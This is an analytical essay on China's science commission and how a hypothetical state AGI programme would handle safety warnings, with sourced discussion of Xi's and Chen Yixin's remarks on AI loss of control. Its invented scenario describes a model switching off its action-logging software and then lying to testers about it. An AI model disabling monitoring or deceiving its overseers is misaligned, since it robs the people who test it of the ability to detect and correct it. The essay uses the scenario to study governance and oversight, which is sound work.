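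The Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced this commission in March 2023. South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* describes it as part of a plan to counter American attempts to contain Chinese technology. The commission is at the level of the Standing Committee and has decision-making authority, according to the University of Marburg's *The Technocracy* (2025).

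Naughton (2023) found no sign of public activity by the commission in its first three months. State media did not reveal that Ding Xuexiang was its head until June 2024 (Zheng, *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*). Ding is the top-ranking vice-premier and a member of the Standing Committee. He began his career in 1982 at a materials research institute in Shanghai, and Naughton considers him technically trained and personally loyal to Xi. He may understand a technical warning more easily than most politicians, though materials science is poor preparation for judging an AI model.

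Naughton expected most of the commission's members to be ministers. The whole science ministry serves as the commission's office, and the encyclopaedia entry *Central Science and Technology Commission* names the science minister, Yin Hejun, as the office's director. The 2023 reform also took the management of research projects away from the ministry so that it could concentrate on strategy. As a result, according to MacroPolo (2024), the commission sets the agenda and the ministry's specialists carry it out.

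The science ministry would have a conflict of interest in an AGI programme. It would serve the body in charge of the schedule, and it would also be responsible for rules that allow a committee to stop the work. The ministry helped write those rules, which were issued in 2023 and cover ethics review.

Cheung (2025) argues in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that the commission brings China almost back to the centralised, Party-led science system of the Cold War. However, the special committee that ran the nuclear programme from 1962 oversaw a handful of weapons projects, while Ding's commission covers all of science and technology. To meet a serious AGI deadline, the leadership would probably have to create a separate headquarters with its own staff.

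### The whole-nation system today

Under Mao, the leadership could assign people, factories and materials to a project. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes today's system as a mix of political command and market incentives. Party leaders choose the missions, ministries and commissions coordinate them, and companies, universities and national laboratories do the work. Banks and investment funds help pay for it.

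This description relies on the Party's own explanations, which probably make the system look more orderly than it is. The Party did not publish the full text of its document on using the system for high technology, as Asia Times noted, so outsiders cannot check who would make the final decision in a dispute.

One existing method is the "innovation consortium", in which a state-owned company leads a group of universities and private companies. Cheung counts about two dozen at the central level, in fields such as industrial software, advanced materials and computing networks. This method would suit AGI badly, because a state-owned company would have to direct private laboratories that know far more about large models than it does.

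The five-year plan points to a looser arrangement. It would give companies that lead national research tasks more freedom to choose the technical route, pick partners, distribute the money and manage progress, and give scientists more authority over how they use their resources. Ben Murphy of CSET told DigiChina that leaders want companies to take a larger role because too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and institutes with weak links to industry.

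The plan also mentions two ways of choosing who does the work. In "open competition", officials publish a task and teams bid to solve it. In "race-track" selection, several teams pursue the same task and officials compare the results. Race-track selection would suit AGI, since nobody knows which approach will succeed, but it would put any team that paused at a disadvantage.

Pooling computing power would be the hardest step. The plan calls for stronger "monitoring and scheduling" of computing power across the country. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says the aim is efficiency, because the network would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Officials who could see where the spare chips were could presumably also reserve them for one project. The plan also proposes studies on building very large computing clusters, which would be easier to control than thousands of scattered chips.

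### A hypothetical deadline

Everything in this scenario is invented, and the steps are inferences from the rules and practices described so far.

In early 2027 the Standing Committee orders Chinese developers to reach AGI by the end of 2029. Ding's commission chooses a large private company, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI as the lead organisations. Each gets 50,000 chips from a national pool and several hundred engineers on loan from universities and other companies. The commission's office reviews their progress every six months and can move chips from one to another.

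A year later, each organisation is training a very large model. Safety researchers test an unfinished version inside a sealed system. The model switches off the software that records its actions, then gives false answers when they ask about it. The researchers want to pause training for eight weeks to find out why. The next progress review is in ten weeks.

At the private company, the researchers take their report to the head of research, who takes it to the founder. A founder with voting control like Liang Wenfeng's at DeepSeek could halt the run the same afternoon, even if a small state shareholder objected. The promised freedom to manage progress would probably allow the founder to pause for eight weeks, but the founder would have to explain the delay at the review and might lose chips to the other two organisations.

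If the founder refused, the researchers could ask the company's ethics committee to suspend the project, or tell the Party secretary, who could inform local officials. The training run would continue in the meantime.

At Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen could probably halt the run for a few days as an ordinary management decision. An eight-week pause would endanger a national deadline, so it would almost certainly count as a major matter. If the laboratory has a Party committee that decides such matters, Zhou would need its agreement.

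Under Party rules, a nearly even vote postpones a decision, which could now work against caution. A divided committee would delay the start of a training run, but a run already under way would continue if the committee split over whether to stop it. The rule makes an exception for emergencies, but members who want the run to continue would deny that there is an emergency.

A divided committee could also refer the dispute up to the city, or to a central body if the laboratory answers to one. Shanghai's Party secretary normally sits on the Politburo and could raise the matter there, but he would know that asking for a delay might make Shanghai look weak beside Beijing.

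At the Beijing Academy, the researchers report to the director, Wang Zhongyuan. The council would have to approve a long pause, but it might not meet for months, so Wang would decide alone at first. City officials on the strategic guidance committee could advise him to continue but couldn't order him to. However, the academy would be using the programme's chips, and its managers would know that these could be taken back.

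All three organisations have now seen the same danger. Wang might pause, the company's founder might continue, and Shanghai might wait for instructions. Only the central leadership could stop all three at once, and it would first have to learn that the three reports described the same problem.

The table shows who would most likely make each decision during such a programme. "Observed practice" means that the person or body listed makes the decision today and would keep it unless whoever set the deadline took it away.

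| Choice | Private company | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Beijing Academy of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The central leadership, if the founder agrees to take part (inference) | The central leadership (inference) | The central leadership, with the council's agreement (inference) |
| Allocating computing power | Managers for the company's own chips (observed practice), the programme's office for pooled chips (inference) | The programme's office for pooled chips (inference) | The programme's office for pooled chips (inference) |
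| Approving a training run | The founder and managers (observed practice) | The director, with the Party committee for the largest runs (inference) | The director, with the council for the largest runs (inference) |
| Approving a release | The cyberspace administration, if it is a public service (written rule) | The cyberspace administration, if it is a public service (written rule) | The cyberspace administration, if it is a public service (written rule) |
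| Stopping work on safety grounds | The founder (inference) or the ethics committee (written rule) | The director and Party committee (inference) or the ethics committee (written rule) | The director and council (inference) or the ethics committee (written rule) |

Safety researchers appear in the table only as possible members of an ethics committee. A programme that kept its models secret would also fall outside the release rules.

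### Why warnings might never reach the top

The most pessimistic prediction is that a deadline would turn safety researchers into advisers whose warnings grow weaker at every level.

This could happen without anyone lying. The researchers in the scenario have seen one model behave badly in one test. Their manager might reasonably ask them to repeat the test. The director might report that the team had found a fault in the monitoring software and was working on it. An official might then list the fault among twenty technical problems in a summary for the commission, next to late deliveries of chips. Each person would have left out only some of the uncertainty, but Ding would read about a software fault instead of a model that deceived its testers.

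Career incentives would also discourage delay. According to the Hoover Institution (2025), one purpose of Ding's commission is to enforce accountability for performance. An official who reports a delay can expect an immediate penalty from the people who control his next job, while the danger from the model may never appear.

Chinese officials also often describe research in military terms. A June 2025 report quoted by the Hoover Institution compares organised research to an elite force that fights "hard battles" for national needs. In a programme described this way, asking for eight weeks to think could look like a lack of commitment.

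The researchers would have little formal power to resist. The five-year plan promises greater freedom to companies and scientists leading a project, who would have the most to lose from a pause.

However, this argument assumes that the leaders of each organisation want to hide the danger. A founder might fear losing control of the company's most valuable model more than losing some chips. If AI laboratories had the nuclear engineers' habit of stopping dangerous work immediately, they could pause briefly, but the longer delay in the scenario would still need approval from above.

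Filtering would also be harder with three organisations than with one. If the Beijing Academy reported the problem honestly, officials could ask the other two whether they had seen it. But officials would need to ask the right question, and competition for chips would give the other two a reason to answer cautiously.

### Why the Party might order a stop

The Communist Party has spent decades preventing the rise of any organisation it can't control. An AI system that deceives its operators would threaten that control in a new way, so the officials who worry most about political stability might be the strongest supporters of safety researchers.

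Someone reporting that a model had escaped its monitoring could cite Xi's own words. In his speech on 17 July 2026, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). An official who ignored the report would be ignoring almost the exact danger that Xi had named in public.

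In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the phrase in January at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in the same forum that Xi had given AI safety more attention than usual at a science conference a few days before the speech. Lu thinks China's leaders saw the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind foreign ones, and take it more seriously now that the gap has narrowed.

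Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a longer warning on 13 September in a magazine run by the cyberspace administration. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes him as writing that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". In David Cowhig's translation of the article, Chen called innovation the main driving force of AI policy and security its "baseline requirement". He also wanted China to speed up work on a system to prevent and control AI risks.

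Chen's support could matter more than any scientist's. He runs the ministry responsible for intelligence and political security and is also its Party secretary. His ministry could presumably warn the top leadership without going through the science ministry or the laboratory's managers. If Xi accepted the warning, he could order every organisation in the programme to stop.

Such an order would avoid a problem that competing companies face. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that companies and democratic governments coordinate to slow AI development, but each company has reason to fear that another will carry on. In a Chinese programme under one commander, Zhou, Wang and the company's founder could all stop at the same time, and none would lose ground to the others. Beijing has also halted things before, such as Ant's listing, which makes this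 outcome more likely.

The five-year plan also calls for "trigger-based" regulation of new industries. As the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes it in her comments for DigiChina, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. A model that switches off its own monitoring should count as such a danger. But Zhang adds that the authorities often wait until a problem is highly visible and politically important. A problem found in a sealed laboratory test may never become either.

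The bigger weakness of this argument is that Xi and Chen may mean something else by control. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share international AI safety researchers' concerns about models that pursue the wrong goals. When officials talk about control, they can mean politics, cybersecurity or dependence on foreign technology. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that defined human control broadly, to include protecting human judgement and power in general.

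Chen's examples also involve people misusing AI. He worries about fake videos, foreign spies who use AI to collect data, and software that finds weaknesses in computer systems. He would probably listen to a safety team that found a model capable of such attacks, but a team that found a model resisting its developers would have to persuade him that this was a similar threat.

Chen also gave a reason to go faster, warning that countries ahead in AI may restrict technology exports and monopolise technical standards. In the same article he called for nationwide mobilisation and self-reliance. A minister who believes that falling behind would threaten the Party might fear an American lead more than an unreliable Chinese model.

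Support from the security services could also limit what the researchers are allowed to say. The ministry could stop the programme, but it might also classify their findings and forbid them to warn colleagues at other laboratories or abroad.

### Why nobody might decide

An AGI deadline might change less than those who set it hoped, because companies, cities and ministries already have their own interests in AI and would probably keep pursuing them under a national programme.

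Cheung writes that even Mao's mobilisation campaigns had to contend with deeply fragmented bureaucratic and economic systems. Campaigns were easier to justify when China faced a serious outside threat. Groenewegen-Lau (2024) argues in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* that the state still struggles to combine the country's research resources because universities and institutes are too far removed from industry. He considers Beijing much more successful at directing industrial development.

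Local interests can weaken a national plan, and computing power is an example. Schaefer describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The new plan is meant to bring this construction under central control. But if the programme's office asked a city for chips the city had paid for, the city would still have good reasons to report that they were already in use.

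Shanghai's leaders have their own AI agenda. In July 2026 the city's Party committee adopted a policy document on making Shanghai a global centre for AI development and governance. Gao lists among the city's strengths chipmakers such as Biren and MetaX and the model developers MiniMax and StepFun. If a national programme chose Beijing's laboratories and Huawei's chips, Shanghai's officials would probably comply publicly while bargaining hard in private.

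Companies also follow Beijing's wishes mainly when they profit from it. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, gives several examples in the DigiChina collection on the five-year plan. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expect it. Sun concludes that the state is shaping market conditions rather than telling companies which models to build.

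In a programme like this, a safety report would become part of the bargaining. The founder might use it to ask for more time or chips. The cyberspace administration might use it to demand a larger role, and the industry ministry might dismiss it to protect the companies it wants to promote. Shanghai could insist that its laboratory would pause only if the others did. The commission might then ask for a joint study, which could take longer than the three training runs.

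This would give safety researchers more influence than they would have if no warnings reached senior officials, because someone would usually have a use for their findings. But they could not expect a consistent result. One laboratory might stop for two months while another trained a more dangerous model, without any official having chosen that outcome.

The argument is weaker if the leadership takes the deadline seriously. China created Ding's commission partly to overcome rivalry between ministries, and a Standing Committee member can settle disputes that two ministers cannot. Zhou Enlai's committee had that kind of authority over the bomb project. Groenewegen-Lau's main complaint also applies less to AI, because private companies do much of the leading research.

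### The facts that would settle the question

The three predictions rest on different assumptions about China, and outsiders could test at least some of them.

The most important unknown is what Xi and the security ministry mean by loss of control. If they include a model that deceives its own developers, the argument for a powerful sponsor becomes much stronger. Their public statements are too vague to tell. Detailed rules would be better evidence, such as a requirement to test whether a model hides its actions or resists being switched off. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to stricter testing before release, but Lu says that China still imposes only modest requirements on the large models themselves.

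It also matters whether a warning can get around the people responsible for the deadline. They would find it much harder to filter warnings if safety teams had to report dangerous results to an outside body that did not depend on the programme's success. China has parts of such a reporting channel, because a Party secretary can talk to local officials and anyone can report a breach of the ethics rules. But no known rule requires a laboratory to tell the central leadership about a dangerous result during training. Xi's call for early warning systems could lead to such a rule, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system quickly. Neither Xi nor Chen has publicly named the body that would receive the warnings.

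Whether companies and cities could keep bargaining with the commission would depend on who controlled chips and staff. If private companies and cities kept their own computing power, they could delay or refuse a central order, and the commission would have to negotiate. If most advanced chips sat in a few central clusters, whoever ran those clusters could start or stop the largest training runs. At present the chips are spread among companies, telecoms operators and local data centres. The five-year plan only promises to study very large clusters, so that degree of central control is still some way off.

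The last uncertainty is how the leadership would weigh the danger of a model against the danger of losing to the United States. Cheung believes that Chinese strategy now assumes hostile competition between great powers, a real chance of regional war and a permanent loss of access to Western technology. Leaders who think this way might tolerate a lot of risk to meet the deadline. But in this scenario they set the deadline themselves and could move it without asking anyone. Nothing Xi or Chen has published shows how long a delay they would accept, or how much evidence they would first want from a safety team.
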